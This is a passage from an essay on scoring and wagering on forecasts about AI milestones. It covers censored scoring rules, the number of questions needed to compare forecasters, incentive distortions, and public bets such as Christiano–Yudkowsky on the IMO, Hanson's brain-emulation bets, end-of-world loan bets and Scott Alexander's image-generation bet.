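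For the CRPS, the scorer stops the integral at c. The method also works for two dates. If only X has arrived by the close, for example, the logarithmic score uses the density the forecast gave to X arriving when it did and Y arriving after the close. The two dates can have different cut-offs, which suits an order claim that gives Y N more months than X to arrive. When the organisers fix the closing dates in advance, the scorer doesn't have to assume anything about why some dates are missing.

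*Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a score called "survival-CRPS" and described it as proper, but Rindt, Hu and colleagues proved in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) that it isn't. If the event happens, the score's integral runs past the closing date to infinity. If the event doesn't happen, the integral stops at the closing date, so probability placed after that date can worsen a forecaster's score but never improve it.

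For example, suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving in exactly five years and will otherwise arrive in 20, and the question closes in ten. An honest forecaster's expected survival-CRPS is 2.5 years. Moving the later 50% from year 20 to year 10, and so claiming that the milestone is certain to arrive by the close, improves the score to 1.25. If the integral stops at the close, both forecasts score 1.25, so the forecaster gains nothing by lying. Rindt and colleagues also proved that the censored logarithmic score is proper.

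The signed gap is harder to handle than either date because its cut-off depends on when X arrives. If X arrives three years before the close, the resolver can observe a gap of up to three years, but if X arrives a month before, the limit is one month. X's date is usually related to the gap, whereas the standard methods for a varying cut-off assume that the cut-off and the gap are unrelated once the scorer has allowed for the known facts. Scoring the two dates jointly avoids this problem because their closing dates are fixed.

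No scoring method can judge what a forecast implies about the time after a question closes. Two forecasters might both give Y a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, but if it hasn't arrived by then, one expects it in 2036 and the other expects it never to arrive. Their scores on a question that closes in 2035 can't reflect that difference. Metaculus treats a date beyond a question's range as the answer to a yes-or-no question about whether the date would fall beyond that range.

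Scoring only the pairs in which both milestones have arrived by a given date favours people who predict short gaps. Suppose there are many pairs in which X is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, and Y follows either one or nine years later, with equal chances. At the end of year ten, a pair with a short gap is complete if X arrived in any of the first nine years, but a pair with a long gap is complete only if X arrived in year one. So 90% of the complete pairs have short gaps, compared with 50% of all pairs.

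On those pairs, a forecaster who honestly gives short gaps a 50% chance has an average Brier penalty of 0.25, while one who says 90% has an average of 0.09. Once every pair is complete, the honest forecaster's average is still 0.25, but the other's has risen to 0.41.

Scoring each claim as soon as it settles reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because some true claims settle sooner than false ones. In this example, where the margin is two years, you can remove the bias by scoring only the pairs in which X arrived by the end of year eight, whether or not Y has followed. The claims about those pairs have all settled, and on average half are true.

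### How many questions it takes

Even with a perfect scoring rule, it takes many questions to tell which forecaster is better. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, considers questions that each have a true probability of 50%. A forecaster who knows this always gets a Brier penalty of 0.25. A rival who is off by ten percentage points averages 0.26, but on any one question luck moves the rival's penalty up or down by 0.1, ten times the 0.01 difference between their averages. The rival still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and a 2% chance after 400.

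The number of questions required rises with the inverse square of the difference between the forecasts. By the same standard as MacKay's 400 questions, it takes 1,600 to detect that a rival is off by only five points. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, which would fit a difference of about six points. The difference between 0.64 and 0.79 is larger, and if 0.79 is right, about 120 independent claims would give the better forecaster a 98% chance of being ahead.

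A forecaster can also be ahead without having a statistically significant lead. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, by a Metaculus employee, simulates a perfect forecaster against a noisy one. At one level of noise, the difference was significant less than half the time, even with 100 questions.

A few milestones produce many questions about order, because k milestones make k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ten make 45. But some answers follow from others, because if A comes before B and B before C, then A must come before C. There are about 35 trillion ways to answer 45 yes-or-no questions but only 3,628,800 ways to put ten milestones in order without ties, so only about one set of answers in ten million is possible.

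A forecaster who guesses an order at random shows how much this matters. If every true order is equally likely, the share of pairs that the guesser gets right varies as much as it would over

9k(k − 1)/(4k + 10)

independent questions. For ten milestones that is 16, not 45. For large k it is about 2.25k, so the evidence grows roughly with the number of milestones, even though the number of pairs grows with its square. At this rate, the equivalent of 120 independent questions requires more than 50 milestones.

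The formula leaves out shared causes, which make the problem worse. Suppose five of the ten milestones are about software and five are about robots. Then 25 of the 45 pairs compare a software milestone with a robot milestone, and one surprise, such as a long stall in robotics, could decide all 25. A forecaster who predicted that one event would appear to have 25 successes.

In its tournaments, Metaculus typically changes the weight of questions it considers highly correlated. For a list of milestones, it seems cleaner to collect one joint forecast of all the dates and score it once. A single score is less impressive than 45 scores, but it avoids giving the impression of 45 separate pieces of evidence.

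### One bit of credit

People want to know what they can infer from a single result about two forecasters who disagreed. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers with different views of how suddenly AI will advance, agreed on this beforehand for one forecast. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. An AI later met that standard in time. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, since "at least 16%" can't be scored.

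The credit is the difference between their logarithmic scores:

- If it happens, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If it doesn't, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) = 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth.

The amounts are lopsided because both men thought the event unlikely. Christiano would have needed to win eight such forecasts to outweigh one win for Yudkowsky. The terms were still fair to Christiano because each man could expect to gain on average by his own probabilities, Christiano 0.04 bits and Yudkowsky 0.05.

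In his original text, Christiano turned the bits into weights. An observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight if the event happened, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if it didn't. This is Bayes' rule, applied as if one of the two must be the right source of probabilities. A bet can produce the same ratios. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 units of play money and they bet at a price of 12%, the average of their forecasts. Each stakes the share that maximises the expected logarithm of his money. If the event happens, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 units and Christiano with 667. If it doesn't, Christiano ends with 1,045 and Yudkowsky with 955.

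A commenter objected that this was far too strong because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. The commenter would have changed the weights by more like 1.05 and 1.005. They also wanted a larger update if AI succeeded in 2022 than in 2025, a distinction that the yes-or-no score discards.

A commenter in the same thread explained that the figures followed from the betting analogy, but gave reasons to update less. Observers already had other evidence about the two men, and it wasn't independent of this result. The forecast also compared a few hours of thought by each man, but people wanted to compare the two men's models of AI. Christiano mostly accepted the objection. He wrote that neither man had particularly careful views on the question, moved the weights to a footnote, and conceded that they were unreasonable as a prescription.

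Despite the objection, Yudkowsky's forecast still scored one bit better on this question. How much more anyone should trust him on a different question, such as how soon robots will be able to run factories once research is automated, depends on how much the two questions have in common, which the scoring rule doesn't measure.

### Reasons to report something else

A proper score makes an honest forecast the best one to enter only if forecasters care about their expected score and the organisers apply the rule to every outcome. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, did not meet the second condition, because it averaged each person's Brier score over the time a question was actually open. In the paper's example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise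 resolves no after a year. The first two weeks determine the whole score if the answer is yes, but only 2/52 of it if the answer is no. A forecaster who believes the chance is 10% therefore gets the best expected score by entering 74% for those two weeks.

An order claim has the same lopsided timing. Until X has arrived and the margin has run out, the claim can only settle as true, so this kind of averaging would push early forecasts too high. Dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length fixes this. Metaculus does this by counting the time left when a question resolves early as zeros, which is why its users sometimes get a surprisingly small score for being right. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the averaging flaw during an earlier US government forecasting programme, but the other participants voted not to correct it.

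When a question resolves also matters to forecasters who discount the future. On a question about antitrust suits, one highly ranked forecaster on the Foretell platform wrote that a yes would earn a lot of points, while a no would probably take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". Forecasters may feel the same way about an order claim with a long margin.

Some outcomes may leave nobody to score the forecast. *Best practices for question writing* gives the example "Will the world end in 2024?", where the best forecast is the lowest the platform allows, whatever you believe. Order claims about superintelligence can have a milder version of this problem. Suppose a forecaster thinks a claim is 60% likely to be true, and that in half of the cases where it is false, nobody will survive to score it. Among scored outcomes, 60 are true for every 20 that are false,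 so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 75%. Switching to another proper score doesn't fix this. The question writer can instead choose earlier milestones, which people would survive, or publish the forecast without scoring it.

Prizes for the top few places tempt forecasters to distort their probabilities, even when every outcome gets a score. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster against 30 others on five questions. Honest forecasts put the perfect forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two of them raised this to 17.3%. MacKay admits to distorting in the opposite direction when he was leading his mathematics department's football tournament with a few games left. He protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. The temptation shrinks as the number of questions grows, but 45 linked pairs reduce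 it less than 45 independent questions would. Organisers can also reduce it by awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their average scores by skipping the hard ones. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.09 should expect to make it worse by answering any question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Skipping is easy with order claims, since any list of milestones contains pairs whose order nobody doubts. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations, so everyone in a comparison should have to forecast every pair.

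## Wagers on which development comes first

Two people who disagree about which of two milestones will come first can bet on it without a tournament. The economist Robin Hanson has made at least two such bets. He thinks the first machines to rival people in general intelligence will be "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, while his opponents expect software that isn't copied from anyone's brain.

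On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson published the terms of a bet with Joshua Fox. The bet settles when artificial general intelligence first controls more computing power than ordinary biological humans do, with human brains counted at some equivalent rate. If emulation-based systems control most of the machines' share at that moment, Fox pays Hanson; otherwise, Hanson pays Fox. The loser owes the value at that time of $3,000 invested in S&P 500 index funds on the day of the agreement.

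The bet has no deadline, so if machines never overtake people, it stays open and nobody pays. The bet is void if its terms "make little sense then", for instance because nobody can tell which systems are emulations or which devices control which others. Hanson and Fox say they will tolerate modest ambiguity.

### Testing the wording

The bet is about which kind of AI dominates first, which need not be the kind that arrives first. Ems could exist for 20 years as slow, expensive curiosities, and Fox would still win if other AI had overtaken them by the time machines passed humans. A kind of AI can also dominate without controlling most computing power. If humans controlled 48% of it, ems 27% and other AI 25%, Hanson would win.

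The terms don't specify how much computing power equals one brain. If two reasonable estimates differ by a factor of 100, and the machines' computing power doubles every year, the two settlement dates are almost seven years apart. The choice of estimate affects the result only if the lead changes between those dates.

The word "control" looks like the bigger gap. When mathematicians direct 10,000 AI agents, as they did on the Navier–Stokes problem, it's unclear whether the people or the agents control the chips. The void clause covers this, but it would be a pity to void the bet over an arrangement that is becoming normal.

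Hanson and Fox did fix one gap with a paragraph added on 16 August. Under it, they must judge whether the winning systems are closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in one human brain or to general algorithms of the sort then appearing in AI journals. Language models clearly fall on Fox's side, because they learn from human writing but copy no brain. A heavily edited em is harder to classify. In another exchange on the blog, a would-be opponent asked about an emulated firefighter with no fear, no need for sleep and no interest in anything but fires. Hanson held that anything that began as a working simulation of a particular brain remains an em, however much someone alters it, but the test added on 16 August might place such a system on Fox's side.

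The bet has no named resolver. One commenter thought it therefore depended entirely on good faith, which people from opposed ideological camps wouldn't extend to each other. Some do, though. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet about whether AI will transform the world economy by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan finds it plausible that the change has happened.

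Hanson's second bet is with Matthew Barnett, who posted it on Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. The question summarises the bet as whether ems "will come before de novo AGI", meaning AGI built from scratch. Taken literally, this depends only on which arrives first, so a single slow em in a laboratory could win the bet for Hanson, though it would not help him win the one against Fox. Resolving the Barnett bet doesn't require measuring anyone's share of computing power, but it does require a definition of the first AGI, which the Fox bet largely doesn't need until machines overtake people. Both bets need a way to distinguish an em from AI that merely borrows ideas from the brain.

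The 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance. If his chance of winning the even-odds bet with Fox were also 3%, he could expect to lose 94 cents of every dollar he staked. On Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, a larger group of 429 forecasters gave emulation a 1.5% chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. The estimate on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073.

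Hanson argues that a mind, like a city or a legal code, contains a huge amount of detailed adaptation that is easier to copy than to reinvent. Language models weaken this argument because training on text has given them a good deal of human detail without anyone scanning a brain.

### Why opponents rarely find a bet

Hanson and his opponents at least expect visibly different machines. Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to write a forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad, but had more trouble with their main disagreement, which is partly about order. Christiano expects years of visibly faster growth before AI becomes overwhelming, similar to the claim that world output will double over four years before it doubles over one. Yudkowsky thinks AGI may just happen one day, as the Wright brothers' first flight did, without earlier progress that people at the time could have used to predict it.

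In a written discussion with Christiano and Cotra, Yudkowsky said that he and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet because each believed his own view fitted the present world, so neither had bold predictions about the next few years. As an example, he imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would offer to bet that this trend would continue, Yudkowsky would protest that his own view predicted the same trend, and they would fail to bet.

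Cotra suggested betting on how many of a set of performance measures would break from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define "break", and expected most measurable trends to continue in the short run, partly because developers target the benchmarks.

In the comments on their Olympiad forecast, Christiano later proposed terms closer to the real dispute. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years before 2045 with real economic growth above 10% a year. For the growth to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible and be sure that the growth came from automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen first. One sign of this would be a year of 50% growth immediately after a year below 10%.

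Four years of 10% growth raise output by 46%, so this is a much easier test for Christiano than a doubling in four years, which takes about 19% a year. However, the 2045 deadline makes the bet depend on dates as well as order. If nothing dramatic happened by then, Christiano would lose to someone who had expected the world to end. His 25% is therefore not his probability that fast growth comes before the end of the world.

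Christiano found it "kind of unsatisfying" that the bet wouldn't pay out until right before the end, and on rather arbitrary conditions, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. A later deadline would raise Christiano's probability but make it even harder for Yudkowsky to win. They never found a clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days", as Christiano put it.

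### The payment problem

Suppose someone gives probability p to winning a bet, and stakes s dollars to win w. Let v be the value to them of a dollar if they win, compared with a dollar if they lose. The bet is worth taking if

w/s > (1 − p)/(p · v).

Suppose someone is 60% confident that superintelligence will precede robot-run factories by more than 24 months, and thinks money will be worth a tenth as much to them if it does. To bet on that outcome, they need odds of at least 6.7 to 1. An opponent who gives it a 20% chance, and values money equally either way, will offer at most 4 to 1. Their probabilities differ by 40 percentage points, yet there is no bet both would accept. If the first person thinks money will be worth nothing to them in that outcome, because nobody will be left or money will have no use, no odds are high enough for them to take the bet.

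A margin makes this worse because the person who expects a long lead can't collect until 24 months after superintelligence arrives, while the opponent can collect as soon as the factories arrive.

### Paying in advance

In the best-known remedy, the person who expects to survive pays first. In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if someone uses an AI under their control to end the world deliberately. A third party can replace the inflation index if it breaks, and the debt passes to heirs.

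Caplan saw this mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. He conceded that it might be a worthwhile way for two prominent people to go on record.

Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has since made at least three similar deals. In the first, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. Colbourn or his heirs must repay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. The second, described in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025), splits the repayment into $3,125 due in July 2026 and $4,375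 due in January 2028, each owed only if more than a billion people are alive. The third, described in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), is with Caplan, who had found no other takers since 2017.

Grilo calculated that he needed at least a 60% chance of getting the €20,000 for the deal to match investing in stocks. Global stocks have returned about 5% a year above inflation since 1900, which would turn €10,000 into €12,000 over the 3.67 years. The last column gives the result of the same calculation for all four deals.

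| Who paid whom | Paid at once | Owed later, before inflation | Wait in years | Yearly rate above inflation | Chance of no repayment at which the payer breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 6% |
| Grilo to PauseAI, for Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 21% | 40% |
| bruce to PauseAI US, for Colbourn | $5,000 | $7,500 in two parts | 1.3 and 2.8 | about 21% | 26% |
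| Caplan to Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 | at least 19% | about 40% |

The column can also be read from the borrower's side. For someone who could otherwise borrow at 5% above inflation, Yudkowsky's deal is a good one if the chance of never having to repay is above 6%, so a person could take it while thinking doom unlikely. Colbourn's deals with Grilo and Caplan require a chance of about 40%. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that doom would keep him from having to repay Grilo.

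The wording of each bet also affects who has to pay. If a catastrophe left 500 million people alive, Yudkowsky would still owe Caplan, but Colbourn would no longer owe bruce.

These deals have fixed dates, but a claim about order may settle in five years or in 20. If money earns 5% above inflation, a promise of $200 plus inflation is worth $157 today if it is due in five years. If it is due in 20, it is worth $75, less than the $100 advanced. The repayment therefore needs to grow with time, and Hanson and Fox's index-fund stake does this without anyone having to guess the date.

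The pair who couldn't agree on a bet about robot factories can then make a deal. The sceptic pays $100 now. The other person repays the value of an index-fund investment made today, but only if the factories arrive in time. The sceptic thinks repayment is 80% likely, so the investment has to be at least $125. The other person thinks it is 40% likely, so they can accept an investment of up to $250.

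The remaining risk is that the borrower won't pay. One of Caplan's readers thought the biggest question was whether both sides, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it. In the discussion of Grilo's bet, one commenter offered to make a similar bet if it was secured on something like a building, but was told that, according to someone who had consulted a lawyer, such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. The forum user bruce published a legal template for this reason, without promising that it would hold up. Collateral also ties up money. Another commenter told Colbourn that he would do better to donate $100 of his own than to lock up $200 to receive $100.

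### Borrowing elsewhere

Another objection in the discussion of Grilo's bet was that Colbourn had overpaid. Zach Stein-Perlman argued that Colbourn could have borrowed 10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about 15,000 after four years, instead of 20,000 plus inflation. An ordinary loan wouldn't be repaid after the end of the world either, so it is already a bet on doom, and on better terms. Stein-Perlman added that a bet like this can't benefit the pessimist personally unless they plan to spend all their money before repayment is due, since any money left when the world ends is of no use to them.

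Colbourn replied that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate might rise above 15% and there was some risk of losing the collateral. He was betting mainly to show how seriously he took the danger. Grilo thought a pessimist should borrow from banks until the banks' terms were no better than the bet's, and then use both.

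Stein-Perlman seems right about anyone with good credit. Caplan similarly remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. But a bank loan can't replace a bet on whether X or Y comes first, because the borrower must repay it in either case, as long as someone is left to collect the debt.

### Choosing an earlier milestone

The other solution is to bet on something that happens while people still want money. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (Moll, 2026) describes one such bet from August. The economist Benjamin Moll and an ally staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter before the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15% above its highest level as of a year earlier. The bet settles as soon as official figures show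 such a quarter, so the winners could be paid in 2030. The stakes rise with consumer prices, but nobody has put money in escrow.

A 15% jump is a lower bar than in some earlier bets. Caplan's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes two that Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in a single year before 2043. In one of them, a 30% jump in energy use also counts. Explosive growth would probably pass 15% before it reached 30%. The stakes in both of Barnett's bets are held as index-fund value because, as Caplan explains, $2,000 in cash would be trivial by 2043 if Barnett were right.

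Bets on early milestones do get settled. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu used near-term achievements as stand-ins for dangerous AI, and both had conceded by the end of 2023. But an offer may not find takers. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson offered 20 to 1 that computers and electronics, then 1.56% of the US economy, wouldn't exceed 5% by 2025, and nobody accepted. He found one opponent at 12 to 1 for a bet that labour's share of US income wouldn't fall below 40%.

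However, this remedy changes the question. MacAskill's side could win without AGI ever arriving, and someone with Yudkowsky's views could expect the world to end before any quarter qualifies. For the robot-factory bet, AI that matches the best research engineers would be a more practical first milestone than superintelligence, but only if both people think the order in which it and the factories arrive tests their disagreement.

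### What agreed odds reveal

Moll's text gives the implied probability of fast growth as 20%, since his side stakes four dollars for every dollar MacAskill's side stakes. If a dollar is worth the same to everyone in every outcome, each person on MacAskill's side should think fast growth more than 20% likely, and each person on Moll's side less. The two sides could accept these odds with beliefs of 21% and 19%, or of 90% and 1%. If a dollar would be worth half as much to MacAskill's side in a fast-growing economy, they would need to think fast growth at least 33% likely to take the bet.

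Eagerness to bet makes the odds an even less reliable guide to the bettors' beliefs. In the discussion of *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (2025), a wager on US unemployment, Dan Keys argued that people who think betting is virtuous accept bets they barely expect to profit from. Thomas Kwa thought odds of 3 to 1 or better for Manheim would have more accurately reflected the midpoint between the two men's beliefs. One participant also valued such a bet as a hedge, because the money would be worth more to them if they won.

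Some bettors have other aims. Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted the world to benefit from Caplan's luck. One critic of Colbourn's bet disliked people presenting a wager as a statement of belief when they expected to lose money and hoped the publicity would make up for it. Colbourn denied expecting a loss, but agreed that signalling was the point.

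Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) repeats its author's remark that a bet is "a tax on bullshit", but says neither side of Moll's bet seems to be bullshitting. That is fair, but a $100 stake over 13 years is only a small penalty for making a claim one doesn't believe.

The terms of a bet are often more informative than the odds. In *Truth Serum*, Caplan argues that a bet gets its force from mutual consent, because once both sides have accepted a measure, the loser can't credibly claim to have "really won". Hanson and Fox's even odds suggest only that each man thought he was more likely than not to win. In their clarifying paragraph, they commit in advance to a way of telling an em from other AI.

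## Wagers on a single AI milestone

Most bets about AI set a deadline for one milestone or one list of milestones. They are still useful to anyone forecasting which of two milestones will come first, because both milestones must be resolvable, and people with something at stake look hard for faults in the wording. Five such bets attracted enough attention to leave a public record of arguments.

### "Correct in every particular"

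In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet $100 against Vitor, one of his commenters, that within three years AI would master compositionality in pictures, which means drawing each thing in a description in the right relation to the others. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and when people asked it for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that really fixing this would require something close to full human intelligence.

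The terms, which Alexander reprints in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, had five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a desert, which a child is crossing on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D image of the astronaut and the fox
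- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, the two men would give the prompts to the best model then available, which Alexander could choose, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images got the scene correct "in every particular". If they disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Allowing ten images per prompt makes the test much easier. A model that draws each scene correctly one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success per prompt, and so a 77% chance of winning the bet. With one image per prompt, its chance of winning would be under 1%.

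Three months later, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen didn't generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he excused a robot that didn't look much like a farmer because the original bet hadn't involved robots. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, whose farmer stood in front of the cathedral. Parti, another Google model, passed two prompts and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit of ten.

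Readers objected. Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that labels data for AI developers, had his team grade the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, its surroundings didn't look much like a cathedral, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait. The phrase "in every particular" doesn't specify how closely the bell must resemble a real one, and two graders gave the same pictures three out of five and one out of five.

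Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) depended partly on whether Chen was satisfied. It had 85 forecasters and stood at 90%. When Chen's team tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2024, they accepted the cat and the farmer. But the raven still didn't have the key, the llama's tail still had no bell, and in the one picture where the fox wore lipstick, the astronaut wasn't quite holding it. Two out of five wasn't enough, so the question resolved No. Traders elsewhere, who had put Alexander's chances at 62%, were outraged, and one of them called Chen an asshole. The forecasters may have been right about how fast the models were improving, but they seem to have misjudged how strictly Chen would grade, even though he had published his first strict verdict before the question opened.

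Alexander gave a score of three out of five to pictures made with Imagen 3 in December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm the score and let the bet continue. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o passed all five prompts. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, though he had to allow for the picture's overall yellow tint to count the ball as red.

Vitor conceded but complained, as Alexander relays in *Open Thread 390*, that Alexander had adjusted the terms to suit the models' limitations, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologised and claimed victory again, all without consulting him. Alexander accepted that this was bad behaviour and apologised. His own retrospective had described the switch to robots as something "we agreed". Models often can't take a test exactly as someone wrote it years before, so the terms should state who may approve a substitute.

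Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic about current AI, accepted the result in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but denied that it showed mastery. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years and so could have entered the training data. Within minutes he had also found other prompts that GPT-4o failed, such as a line of characters that included a one-armed person and a bear with three heads. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also did well on fresh prompts of about the same difficulty, and that he had already shown it failing a harder one. These positions are compatible, because the five prompts tested only one level of difficulty. Secret prompts, or a fixed procedure for producing new ones on the day, would have dealt with the worry about training data.

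### Several versions of one gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked their reputations on forecasts about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), but they never quite agreed on which event they were forecasting. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for an AI that can win gold, whose rules require developers to open-source their system before the first day of the exam. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and gave a 16% probability that the "technical capability" would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% probability that a system built before an exam could win gold on it.

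The difference between Yudkowsky's wording and Christiano's caused an argument before any AI had won gold. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. One trader wanted somebody to try OpenAI's new o3-mini on the 2024 exam, and thought a gold should count if OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen the problems. Another replied that the result would be irrelevant because OpenAI had built o3-mini after that exam, and bet 10,000 units of play money on No. The first trader's case was reasonable under Yudkowsky's wording but weak under Christiano's. Christiano then wrote in the discussion that he would judge only on the 2025 exam.

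In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement discussed in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. It worked within the contestants' time limits and without tools, and three former medallists graded its proofs for OpenAI. The company didn't plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. On 21 July, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's system had also reached gold, and that the Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its solutions.

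| Version of the milestone | What it required | After July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge | developers release the system before the exam | not met by OpenAI or Google |
| Christiano | developers build the system before the exam | met, if one trusts the companies about when they built it |
| Yudkowsky | the capability exists by the end of 2025 | met |

Outsiders can't easily check the middle row. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's project started a few months before the exam. That fits Christiano's clause, but readers have only the company's word for when the model was finished.

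Traders could be right about AI's mathematical ability and still lose if their market had a different clause. After the gold results, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at 5%, partly because a paper had reported success with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before the exam. But the researchers had built software around the model and given it small hints on two problems, and traders disagreed about whether that still counted as the published model. "Yes" shares sold for a tenth of a cent in a real-money market, listed on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, whose outcome depended on the Grand Challenge and a second prize contest.

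Manifold's main market had been near 85% earlier in the year, was at 45% just before the exam, and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The remaining 7% presumably reflected doubts about OpenAI's grading and about whether either man would acknowledge the result. The terms set no deadline for this acknowledgment, so the market's resolution date is a poor substitute for the date the capability arrived. Manifold also had a cash version of the market, which it annulled on 9 December 2024, seven months before the exam. A reader could easily mistake that page's "resolved Dec 9" for the verdict.

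Winning gold also depends on how hard the year's problems are. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI argues that AI systems could already solve easy and medium problems, and that Google's system had solved a medium-hard one from the American olympiad in May 2025. By one commenter's count, 2025 was the first year in 20 in which five of the six problems were this easy. The exam also takes place only once a year, so a system that becomes good enough in August can't reach the milestone until the following July.

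Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the exam's hardest problem by 2025. He defined "hardest" in advance as problem 6, or problem 3 if the subjects of the two problems made problem 6 likely to be easier for a machine. Every system failed problem 6 in 2025. In July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, several systems got a perfect score of 42. Two milestones that both sound like "AI masters the Olympiad" therefore arrived a year apart.

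### Tests that were easier than they looked

The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered in April 2022 had the most detailed criteria of its time. They bet that no more than one of seven things would happen by the start of 2026:

- an AI scores above 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects
- a developer trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with computing worth $1 billion
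- an AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- an AI solves more than 80% of the hardest programming problems in a set called APPS at the first try
- an AI wins Olympiad gold, under Christiano's criteria
- a robot washes dishes, unloads the dishwasher and stacks the cabinet, at close to human speed and with an error rate below 1%
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

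Tomás B. took the bet at even odds, with $500 on each side. Nathan Helm-Burger took a version that runs to 2030 and put up $1,500 against $500.

"No more than one of seven" is a stronger claim than it sounds. If the seven items are independent and each has a 23% chance of happening, the claim has about a 50% chance of being true. If they all happen together or not at all, that chance rises to 77%. The items were partly correlated, because one advance in language models could satisfy several at once but would help little with washing dishes.

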